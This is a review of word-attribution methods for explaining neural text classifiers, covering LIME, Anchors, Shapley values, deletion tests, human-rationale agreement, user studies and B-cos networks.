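Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, found that LIME and Anchors disagree even on classifiers simple enough for anyone to read, so the complexity of networks cannot be the only cause of disagreement between methods. Anchors looks for the shortest list of words that is enough to keep the label. To test a list, it makes copies of the text, deleting each word outside the list with a probability of one half, and accepts the list if at least 95% of the copies keep the label.

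One of their classifiers calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the highest score and "not" and "bad" smaller positive ones. Anchors returns only "good", because that word is enough to make the review positive. Its result doesn't show that the classifier also treats "not" and "bad" together as positive.

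Another classifier requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors lists both words. With a fifth "very", it lists only "good", although the classifier still requires both. This happens because Anchors deletes each occurrence separately. The probability that at least one "very" survives is 1 − (½)⁴ = 93.75% with four copies, just below the threshold, and 96.9% with five, above it.

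Lopardo and Garreau then used logistic regression, where the weights reveal the truly most important words, and measured how well each method recovered them. A value of 1 means complete agreement:

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

LIME is clearly better than Anchors at this task, but the task suits it. LIME fits an additive model, which should easily recover additive weights, while Anchors looks for words that are sufficient for the prediction, and these needn't have the largest weights. Much of the disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different things under the same name, "the important words".

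### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what users can infer from such scores about a network's behaviour. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME is not complete.

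The theorems concern questions about what would happen if one input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues work out two examples:

- Recourse: would raising this input raise the output or lower it? A rejected loan applicant needs to know this.
- Spurious features: does the output depend on this input at all near the present case? An auditor needs to know this.

Suppose an auditor uses a rule such as "if the score is far from zero, the network depends on this input". If the rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting the dependence in every network that has it, then it also has at least an 80% chance of giving a false alarm for some network that doesn't. Someone who ignored the scores and said "yes" 80% of the time would do equally well. The same holds for any rule and any percentage.

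The proof uses the fact that completeness ties the scores to the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour they like for the network near the case, then adjust its behaviour elsewhere to give the score any value. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near the case can therefore have the same score. The proof requires a family of networks flexible enough to allow these adjustments, and ordinary neural networks meet this requirement.

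The same trick works for Shapley values of words, although the theorems assume inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or absent. In a text of n words, the effect of deleting a word from the full text has a weight of only 1/n in that word's Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to the effects of deleting it from texts that already lack other words, and these can offset any effect in the full text. The two "not happy" networks with equal Shapley values are the smallest example.

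The worst case over all possible networks may not be typical of trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For both questions, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe how the network behaves near the case being explained, but they did no better than guessing on images. None of the datasets contained text, and deleting a whole word is a larger change than the small shifts in pixels and table entries they tested, so the results may not fully apply to text classifiers.

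They advise deciding on the question first and then running the model to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model depends on any of ten continuous inputs. The test would catch at least 90% of the dependent models with no false alarms, provided the output doesn't change too abruptly. This is easier with text, where two runs show exactly what deleting "happy" does to the logit, and 1,024 runs cover every combination of ten words. But a user must know which words to ask about, and word scores are still useful for choosing them.

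### Word scores for prompted language models

A large language model can classify a text without fine-tuning if the prompt describes the labels. When the model's weights are available, the logit of the word that names a label can serve as that label's score, and all the methods above apply. Many of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, which return no gradients or attention weights, so the only usable methods are those that delete words and measure how the output changes. If the server returns only the label and no probability, most single deletions change nothing, and a user has to delete many words at once or repeat each request to see any effect.

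The number of runs soon becomes a problem, and methods that also look for interactions need even more runs than LIME. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX, the interaction method from the previous section, needs about 20,000 runs for a text of 100 words when it allows for interactions of up to five words. That is far fewer than the number of possible interactions but, as they say, too many for a large model.

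Their own method, ProxySPEX, reached the same fidelity with about a tenth of the runs. They tested it with 2 × n × log₂(n) to 8 × n × log₂(n) runs for n words, or roughly 4,900 to 19,800 runs for 300 words. Its result gives the interactions, and a formula can calculate Shapley values from it without further runs.

Scoring larger units also reduces the number of requests. Butler and colleagues scored whole sentences in one task with Llama 3.1. Deleting one sentence at a time from a 15-sentence text takes only 16 requests. The task was question answering, not classification, and they measured how unlikely the model was to give its original answer once parts of the text were removed. A sentence score also doesn't show which word in the sentence mattered.

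The easiest option is to prompt the model to name the words that decided its label. This takes one request, but the answer is generated text, not a measurement. A model trained on many film reviews can name the words that usually make a review negative, whether or not they affected this label. The contradictory reasons that Llama 4 Maverick gave for similar climate sentences are a reason for caution. A user can check the answer by deleting the named words. If the logit barely changes, either those words had no influence or other words in the text carry the same information. Deleting the other words as well would help to distinguish the two cases.

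### A language model as the explainer

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a test of a related idea, in which a language model scores words for a different network. The network was BioLinkBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical literature, which they had fine-tuned to decide whether a medical study is methodologically rigorous. Their test set of 200 studies deliberately included many difficult ones, so the classifier's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 87.9% in ordinary validation.

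The explainer was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It could call a function that masked any tokens it chose and returned the classifier's new output. It first masked each token separately, then masked 10 to 30 combinations of tokens in each of ten rounds, and finally scored each token. It saw the tokens themselves in one setup and only their position numbers in the other.

Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens in order of their scores and averaged the change in predicted probability, counting a change in the direction that the score implied as positive. Higher values are better:

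| Method | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP (partition explainer) | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o with the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o with positions only | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's scores were almost unrelated to the other methods' scores, with correlations of at most 0.03. It scored "pilot" as evidence of rigour, whereas the word was evidence against rigour according to both SHAP and the human assessors' criteria. It was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per study.

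GPT-4o had enough information to do better, because it was given the effect of masking each token by itself, and a short program could have ranked the tokens by those effects. Zhou and colleagues didn't include such a ranking, which would have shown how much was lost when GPT-4o turned hundreds of outputs into scores. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and the study used only one set of instructions for each version. The result is a reason to leave the arithmetic to a program, but it doesn't show whether a language model can faithfully explain its own labels, because GPT-4o was explaining another network.

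SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two established methods, did equally well on this test, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.37. SHAP was better at finding tokens that counted against rigour, and Integrated Gradients was better at finding those that counted in favour. Across the whole collection, both picked out sensible terms such as "randomly", "blind" and "cohort". For a single study, however, a reader could get a noticeably different list of words from each method, and the overall test results give no reason to prefer either list.

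## Testing word scores against the classifier and against people

In the masking test by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did equally well even though they often picked different words. This result is hard to use without knowing what the test can detect. Researchers check word scores by deleting the top-scored words and measuring how the classifier's output changes, by comparing those words with the ones people marked, or by showing them to readers and recording whether the readers make better decisions. Scores can do well on one check and badly on another.

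### Deleting the top-scored words

The two best-known deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for models that give reasons for their labels. Both tests use p, the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the full text. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the first as

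comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-scored words)

For sufficiency, the classifier receives only the top-scored words, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) explains:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-scored words alone)

If the scores are faithful, deleting the top words should lower the probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should hardly lower it (low sufficiency).

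In an additive classifier with a constant of 0, a film review might contain only three words with scores: "superb" (+3), "moving" (+2) and "slow" (−1).

| Text given to the classifier | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| the full review | 4 | 0.982 |
| the review without "superb" and "moving" | −1 | 0.269 |
| only "superb" and "moving" | 5 | 0.993 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.982 − 0.269 = 0.713. Sufficiency is 0.982 − 0.993 = −0.011, slightly below zero because the probability is higher when the two words appear without "slow". A poor explanation consisting of "superb" and "slow" would score 0.101 on both measures, since the logit is 2 with only those words and also 2 without them.

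Both measures depend on how many words are deleted, so testers often try several numbers and average the results. They also depend on the classifier. Suppose a review contains ten words that each add 1 to the logit. Deleting any three of them lowers the logit from 10 to 7, which changes the probability by less than 0.001. The scores are exact, yet comprehensiveness is practically zero because the other seven words are still enough to produce the label. A single value therefore means little unless it is compared with values for other methods, or for random words, on the same classifier and texts.

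Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used a simpler test in which they deleted tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, until the label changed. For BERT on the film-review excerpts of SST-2, they had to delete 22% of the tokens in SHAP's order, 38% in Integrated Gradients' order and 61% in a random order. When they put random numbers into the network's final layers and repeated the test, SHAP's order still required only about half as many deletions as a random order.

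Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanation methods. That seems too harsh, because a network with random final layers still computes its output from the words, and a faithful method should find the words that output depends on. But the result does mean that success on a deletion test is not evidence that the network has learned anything about its task.

### Texts unlike the training data

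Deletion tests have the same weakness as Shapley values. A text with half its words masked may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the masked words mattered.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trace the problem to how these networks are trained. Pretraining usually masks 12 or 15% of the tokens and fine-tuning masks none, but a deletion test may mask any share of them, up to the whole text. When they masked every token, networks with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a program that always picks the most frequent class, which they should at least have matched with no words to go on.

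In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the top-scored parts of every training example and then retraining the model. The retrained model has seen such gaps in training, but retraining takes a lot of computing time, and the result describes a new model instead of the one in use. The choice of deleted words can also reveal the correct label. *Gender Bias in Explainability* describes a faster remedy, which is to remove tokens only partly. The program sets some of the numbers that represent a token to zero, and the token's score determines how many. The altered text is closer to real text, though a token with most of its numbers set to zero is still an unusual input.

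### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues' solution is to accustom the network to missing words while it learns the task. The procedure has four steps:

1. During fine-tuning, the program leaves half of each batch of texts complete. For every text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.
2. It decides when to stop training by checking the network on two copies of the validation texts, one complete and one randomly masked.
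3. After training, a statistical test compares the network's internal numbers for the masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. It raises an alarm if the test texts look unfamiliar.
4. To test a set of word scores, the program masks the top 10% of the tokens, computes new scores for what remains, masks another 10%, and continues until nothing is left. The scores count as faithful if accuracy falls faster than with random masking.

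The program recomputes the scores at every stage because a word can become more important once another word with the same meaning has gone.

RoBERTa networks with masked fine-tuning were at least as accurate on complete texts as networks with ordinary fine-tuning on all 16 datasets, and more accurate on some. Training took roughly twice as many passes over the data, and some runs of the larger network failed to converge on two artificial reasoning datasets.

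The next table gives results for SST-2. Each figure is the gap between accuracy with random masking and accuracy with masking by score, averaged over all masking levels.

| Word scores | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 |
| Effect of masking each token by itself | 51.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 |
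| Gradient, size only | 12.2 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 |

Masking one token at a time, the simplest method, beat Integrated Gradients by about 20 points, and multiplying the gradient by the input did worse than chance. The search looks for the order that does best on this same test, so its top result is less meaningful than it seems. Signed scores also have an advantage over unsigned ones, because they can be used to mask only the words that favour the correct label, which pushes the network towards the wrong one.

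Madsen and colleagues could not show that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because the test isn't valid for the ordinary networks they would have to compare. The method also relies on networks trained to fill in masked tokens, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and would need extra work for GPT-type models. It slightly changes what a score means, too, because the network is trained to predict the label from whatever words are left. If someone masks "not" in "not happy", the network predicts the label for a text with an unknown word before "happy", rather than for "happy" alone.

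### Different random starts, different words

Training the same network twice on the same data produces two slightly different networks, because training involves random choices. Zafar and colleagues trained such pairs from four pretrained networks on four datasets. The two networks in a pair started with identical pretrained parts and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top. They gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

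On the texts where the labels agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the two lists of tokens ranked in the top quarter. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap ranged from 35% to 82%, depending on the dataset, the network and the explanation method, and averaged 65% for SHAP and 56% for Integrated Gradients. Two lists of 40 tokens share about 21 tokens at 35% overlap and 36 at 82%, while random lists would share about 10.

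Plain gradients averaged 68%, but they also had a 69% overlap between a trained network and a copy whose final layers held random numbers. Some overlap was expected because the copy kept the rest of the trained network. Even so, the size of a gradient seems to depend little on the final layers, which turn the text's representation into a label. For SHAP, the overlap was only 29%.

In a larger experiment from March 2026, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*) fine-tuned 200 networks per dataset with different random choices and kept those with no significant difference in accuracy. They computed word scores by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers, and correlated each network's scores with the average of the other networks' scores.

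In an artificial task, one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James". The networks' scores agreed almost perfectly and picked out the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. The method has to distribute its scores over the words in a sentence, and none of the words in these sentences was evidence for the label.

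On real texts, scores were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than for telling news reports from opinion pieces (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts differ more in vocabulary, although the two collections also differ in text length. They recommend simpler models wherever these are just as accurate. One such model, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, gives the same scores each time it is trained on the same data, because only one set of weights is best for that data.

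Unstable scores can still be faithful. Zafar and colleagues call their paired networks functionally equivalent and argue that such networks should have equal scores, but the networks agree only on the labels of complete texts. They may respond differently to a text with half its words missing, and SHAP measures those responses. As with equally accurate additive classifiers, each list of words may accurately describe its own network without being a fact about the language of the texts.

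### A frontier for clinical text

If researchers could measure explanation quality, they could plot it against accuracy to see how much of one they must give up for the other. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, using hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The classifiers used the information available at admission to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

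Naylor and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a patient who died above one who survived. They used two measures of explanation quality, and lower is better for both. Infidelity is the error in using the word scores to predict how small random noise in the input changes the output. Sensitivity (local Lipschitz) is how much the scores change when similar words replace about a tenth of the original ones.

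| Classifier and source of the word scores | AUC | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird, Integrated Gradients | 0.836 | 0.0344 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, gradients | 0.836 | 0.0643 | 32.8 |
| Logistic regression, its own scores | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.8 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.811 | 0.0018 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.811 | 0.0019 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.793 | 0.0006 | 0.1 |
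| Explainable boosting machine, its own scores | 0.765 | 0.0036 | 2.1 |

BigBird is a transformer for long texts, and an explainable boosting machine adds up a separately learned curve for each word. The frontier is the set of classifiers that no other classifier beats on both performance and explanation quality. On these figures, it runs from BigBird through logistic regression to the random forest. Moving from BigBird to logistic regression lowers AUC by 2.5 points and divides infidelity by about 18. The explainable boosting machine is not on the frontier because logistic regression is better on every measure.

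Classifiers short enough to read in full did badly. A set of 50 simple rules scored 0.735, and a decision tree built by a program that searches for the best possible tree scored 0.510, barely better than guessing. Three other transparent methods could not finish within the limits on time and computing power. The notes contain too many different words for algorithms that search through word combinations.

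The AUC figures are more trustworthy than the explanation scores. Logistic regression's own word scores are by definition what it computes, yet SHAP's estimates of them got a slightly better infidelity. For one patient, SHAP's list of top words matched the true list except for one word, while LIME's shared only two words with it. Yet LIME's average infidelity was within 2% of the true scores'. A measure that doesn't separate such different lists is a weak test of faithfulness. The random forest, which combines many decision trees and is not transparent, had the best infidelity, perhaps because small amounts of noise rarely change a decision tree's output. Naylor and colleagues also had to add the noise to word representations for BigBird but to TF-IDF values for the other models, so part of the eighteenfold gap may come from the inputs. They call the results for the true scores counterintuitive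 and ask for better ways to apply infidelity to text.

### Agreement with words that people marked

ERASER also tests plausibility by comparing a program's top words with the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Suppose people marked five words and the program's top five include three of them. Precision and recall are both 3/5, so the F1 score is 0.60. A stricter measure, IoU-F1, divides the number of shared words by the number of different words on the two lists combined, and usually counts a match only if the result is at least one half. Here the result is 3/7, or 0.43, so the program's list counts as a miss.

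Much of this work uses HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues, 2021), the first hate-speech dataset with marked words. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful and marked the words that justified the label. They often disagreed, with agreement of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the words on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is therefore often no single correct list of words to compare word scores with.

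Muscato and colleagues tested BERT networks that had learned from the marked words as well as the labels. One method, MRP, first trains the network to predict hidden marks and then fine-tunes it on the labels. Another, SRA, trains the network on the labels while steering its attention towards the marked words. In both cases the word scores are attention weights. Four of the ten networks show the pattern:

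| Method and marks used in training | Accuracy | Agreement (IoU-F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, words most people marked | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| MRP, graded marks | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.370 | 0.095 |
| SRA, words most people marked | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| SRA, random sample of words | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.380 | −0.010 |

The network that agreed best with people was the least accurate, and two networks with the same accuracy had agreement scores of 0.141 and 0.498. On a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, the most accurate network (91.8%) scored 0.347 for agreement, and the one that agreed best (0.716) was 90.4% accurate. Muscato and colleagues ran each setting from only one random start, so small differences in accuracy may be noise. The differences in agreement are much larger and seem to depend mainly on how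 the network learned from the marks.

The MRP network with an agreement of 0.141 also had the highest comprehensiveness of all ten, so choosing an explanation by agreement would have ruled out the one that did best on a test of faithfulness. But the SRA networks did better on sufficiency, so the two deletion tests also gave conflicting results.

### A network that learns to mark words

If agreement with people is the goal, a program can learn to produce it. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, January 2026) presented such a program, called ExpNet. It leaves a fine-tuned BERT unchanged and takes 24 numbers for each token from BERT's last layer. Twelve measure the attention from the marker at the start of the text to the token, and twelve measure the attention in the opposite direction. A small network with one hidden layer turns these numbers into the probability that a person would mark the token.

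Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third. The tasks were hate speech (HateXplain), sentiment (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). People had marked the words in HateXplain. For the other two tasks, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts, and two people checked marks on test texts. The figures are F1 scores for agreement with the marked words:

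| Word scores | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Random choice of words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet led on all three tasks, although it had not been trained on the task it was tested on. Some of its lead may come from the rules of the comparison, which made the other methods select a fixed number of words per text but let ExpNet mark any number. On a measure that depends solely on the ranking of the words, ExpNet was best only on SST-2. On CoLA, all 12 other methods did worse than a random choice of words.

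Mihaila argues that agreement with people is a more principled test than deletion, because deletion produces texts unfamiliar to the classifier. But the low scores of SHAP and LIME on HateXplain don't show that they are wrong about BERT, since BERT may depend on words that people would not mark. ExpNet was trained to predict which words people mark, and its training didn't reward finding the words that change BERT's output. A dictionary of insults could agree quite well with the marks in HateXplain without any access to the classifier.

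Suppose a classifier calls a post hateful because it names a minority, while people marked the insult in the next sentence. An explanation that highlights the insult matches people's marks but hides the classifier's fault. A faithful explanation highlights the name of the minority and scores low on agreement, although an auditor needs it to find the fault. Mihaila also left out every text that BERT had labelled wrongly. This is standard practice, but people's reasons and the classifier's are most likely to differ on those texts. Mihaila accepts part of this point and advises readers to treat ExpNet's output as explanations "aligned with annotator reasoning patterns".

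### Whether highlighted words help readers

Explanations are supposed to help people, so researchers also test them on people. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the comparison of random starts that same year, tested whether highlighting whole sentences helps people more than highlighting single words. They had a technical reason to expect that sentences would work better. With BERT on IMDB film reviews, two networks with different random starts picked exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of the reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Identical lists are more likely for sentences because a review has far fewer sentences than words. On Wikipedia articles, the word lists were more stable than the sentence lists.

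Zafar and colleagues asked crowd workers to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Workers were randomly assigned to see plain text, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights were based on SHAP scores for a BERT classifier and covered about 10% of the text, whether they marked words or sentences. The researchers collected 2,150 answers on the reviews and 1,950 on the articles, and compared them with the true labels.

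| Highlights | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: time | Articles: accuracy | Articles: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Highlighted words did not help workers on either task. On the reviews, workers who saw them were seven points less accurate than workers who saw plain text. With about 700 answers per group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the articles, workers who saw highlighted words were about as accurate as those who didn't, but took over a third longer on average.

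The advantage of highlighting sentences rather than words is less certain. Zafar and colleagues describe it as significant, but the differences in accuracy (p = 0.03 and p = 0.10) did not meet the threshold of 0.017 they had set for comparing pairs of conditions. On the reviews, plain text worked better than either kind of highlighting. They suggest that highlights may help only when a task is hard, as judging promotional tone evidently was.

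*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a reason why difficulty should matter. A program computes an explanation from the text and the predicted label, so the explanation adds no information to them. The paper proves that an ideal reader, who already draws every possible conclusion from the text and the label, gains nothing from the explanation. Highlights can help real readers only by making them notice something they would have missed.

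Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so at most a small part of the gain came from LIME's choice of words. In the other experiment, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People can already see whether a review is positive, so explanations had little to add. Guo and colleagues suggest testing readers without explanations first, to see whether explanations could help.

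Other evidence is mixed. *HoT* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which good highlights saved readers time and effort, while poor ones made them less accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which highlights in the text helped people judge whether an AI's answer was correct. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites studies of fact-checking in which word scores hardly improved people's judgement of claims but could lead them to follow advice that was demonstrably wrong.

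People tend to prefer explanations written in sentences to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model, for a classifier that detects fake product reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the average rating was 1.3 for how understandable the explanations were and 1.2 for trust. Ratings for understanding, satisfaction, trust and help with the decision were almost perfectly correlated, so they probably reflect one overall impression. The study did not measure whether the written explanations helped people identify more of the fake reviews.

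People can prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

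## Networks designed to produce their own word scores

Some researchers have changed the network so that its own computation produces word scores, instead of estimating them after training. In a B-cos network, the whole computation reduces to a weighted sum over the words. Other designs pick out a few words and classify the text from those alone, or learn during training how much of each word's information to use.

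### A weighted sum whose weights change with the text

Most steps in a neural network are weighted sums. Between them are simple functions such as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For any one text, this function multiplies each number it receives by either 1 or 0, so the network as a whole amounts to a single weighted sum:

f(x) = W(x) · x + b(x)

Here x stands for the numbers that represent the text, W(x) for the weights and b(x) for a constant. The weights and the constant can differ from text to text, unlike those of a bag-of-words classifier.

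W(x) · x seems to supply a score for each word, but b(x) gets in the way. Take an invented network for the "not happy" example, in which h is 1 if the text contains "happy" and n is 1 if it contains "not":

logit = 2h − 0.5n − 3.5 × max(0, h + n − 1)

This network produces all four logits of the example. When both words are present, the formula simplifies to −1.5h − 4n + 3.5. The word scores are then −1.5 and −4, which add up to −5.5, but the logit is −2. The difference of 3.5 comes from the "−1" inside the brackets, a constant called a bias term, which belongs to neither word. BERT has thousands of bias terms, and there is no obvious way to divide their effect among the words of a text.

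Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, solve this problem by removing every bias term. They also identify a second problem, that an ordinary network's weights respond to much that is unrelated to the task. For an ordinary BERT, W(x) · x highlighted the irrelevant words "why" and "smell" in one harmless post.

### The B-cos formula

Böhle and colleagues introduced B-cos networks for images in 2022. These networks replace each weighted sum with

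B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. With B = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum without a constant. A larger B shrinks the output, and shrinks it most when input and weights match poorly. For an input of length 2, the outputs are:

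| Cosine | B = 1 | B = 1.5 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (good match) | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 (poor match) | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

The well-matched input counts 8 times as much as the other at B = 1, 23 times at B = 1.5 and 181 times at B = 2.5. Because the formula scales the weights to length 1, training can get a strong output only by turning them towards patterns that occur in the texts and help with the task. Wang and colleagues call this effect alignment pressure. For any given text the extra factor is a fixed number, so the step is still a weighted sum.

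### From BERT to a word's score

Wang and colleagues convert a pretrained BERT in four steps:

1. They delete all bias terms, including those in the attention and normalisation layers.
2. They replace the weighted sums with B-cos versions that start from BERT's pretrained weights.
3. They remove the tanh function from the layers that compute the logits. It could also be written as a weight times its input, but the program can't calculate that weight reliably when the input is close to zero.
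4. They fine-tune the network on the task with an error formula that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This rewards a high logit for the right class, not just one higher than the others.

The rest of BERT can stay as it is, because attention is a weighted sum once its weights have been computed, and the remaining activation function multiplies each number by a factor that depends on that number.

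To explain a label, the program multiplies the weights of all the layers together, which gives 768 weights for each token. It multiplies these by the 768 numbers that represent the token at the input and adds up the products to get the token's score. The scores of all the tokens, including the markers at the start and end of the text, add up to the logit. On IMDB reviews, computing the scores took 0.08 seconds per text, compared with 0.76 for DecompX (a post-hoc method that traces each token's contribution through the layers), 6.8 for LIME and 37 for an estimate of Shapley values.

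### The loss of accuracy

Wang and colleagues say the converted networks perform on a par with ordinary ones on AG News and HateXplain, with a loss of about 1 point. Their detailed results show a larger loss on HateXplain, which they reduced to the labels "toxic" and "not toxic". Ordinary BERT reached 80.8% and the B-cos version 78.6%.

Accuracy fell more on IMDB. The drop was 4.21 points in the first version of the paper, with B = 1.5, and 3.06 points (from 94.06% to 91.00%) in a revised version that lowered B to 1.25. The smaller drop still means about 50% more errors, and it removes much of the transformer's advantage over a linear SVM, which Shanto and colleagues measured at 89.6% on IMDB, though with a different set-up.

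More training recovered part of the lost accuracy. The converted BERT reached 92.87% on IMDB when it was trained to fill in masked words in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, for 20 passes, before fine-tuning. Its word scores also did better on a test of faithfulness. Ordinary BERT did not get this extra training. A B-cos network that started from random weights reached only 88.25%, so the pretrained weights remain useful even though the conversion changes every layer that uses them.

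Accuracy also depends on B. On HateXplain, it peaked at 79.2% with B = 1.25 and fell to 73.6% with B = 2.5. Raising B makes the explanation tidier, but comprehensiveness peaked at B = 1.5 and had halved by B = 2.5, where most tokens had scores close to zero and their order meant little.

### Comparison with post-hoc scores

Wang and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency in percentage points, averaged over removing or keeping the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens. They also devised a pointing game, which doesn't require deleting tokens. It joins two texts from different classes, such as a sports report and a science report, and computes word scores for each label. The result is the percentage of a label's positive scores that falls on the text with that label. Scores that ignore the label, such as attention weights, get 50%.

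Each cell in the following table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), sufficiency (lower is better) and the pointing game score (higher is better). The post-hoc methods explain an ordinary BERT.

| Word scores | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 45.0 / 0.1 / 80.3 | 51.5 / 6.1 / 60.2 | 22.6 / 14.3 / 57.6 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 / 0.5 / 82.9 | 58.3 / 2.4 / 71.3 | 44.9 / 2.4 / 67.2 |
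| DecompX | 52.2 / 0.9 / 84.5 | 57.9 / 2.4 / 63.3 | 44.9 / 2.7 / 66.8 |
| B-cos | 64.2 / −1.3 / 87.9 | 74.2 / −2.9 / 70.4 | 59.7 / −4.9 / 77.6 |

B-cos leads everywhere except in the pointing game on IMDB, where Shapley sampling is slightly ahead. With RoBERTa instead of BERT, DecompX beats B-cos in the pointing game on AG News by 90.4 to 86.6. The paper's summary, "consistently more faithful", is therefore a little too strong.

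A more important reservation is that the table compares explanations of different networks, and a deletion test depends on the network as well as on the scores. The first version of the paper also applied LIME to the B-cos BERT, which makes it possible to separate the two. The figures are for comprehensiveness:

| Scores and network | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on ordinary BERT | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
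| LIME on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos scores on B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Applying LIME to the B-cos network closes between half and nearly four fifths of its gap to the built-in scores. That part of the gap arises because the B-cos network's output reacts more strongly when its important words are removed. On the same network, the built-in scores still beat LIME by 5 to 19 points, and this smaller margin is the better evidence that they are more faithful.

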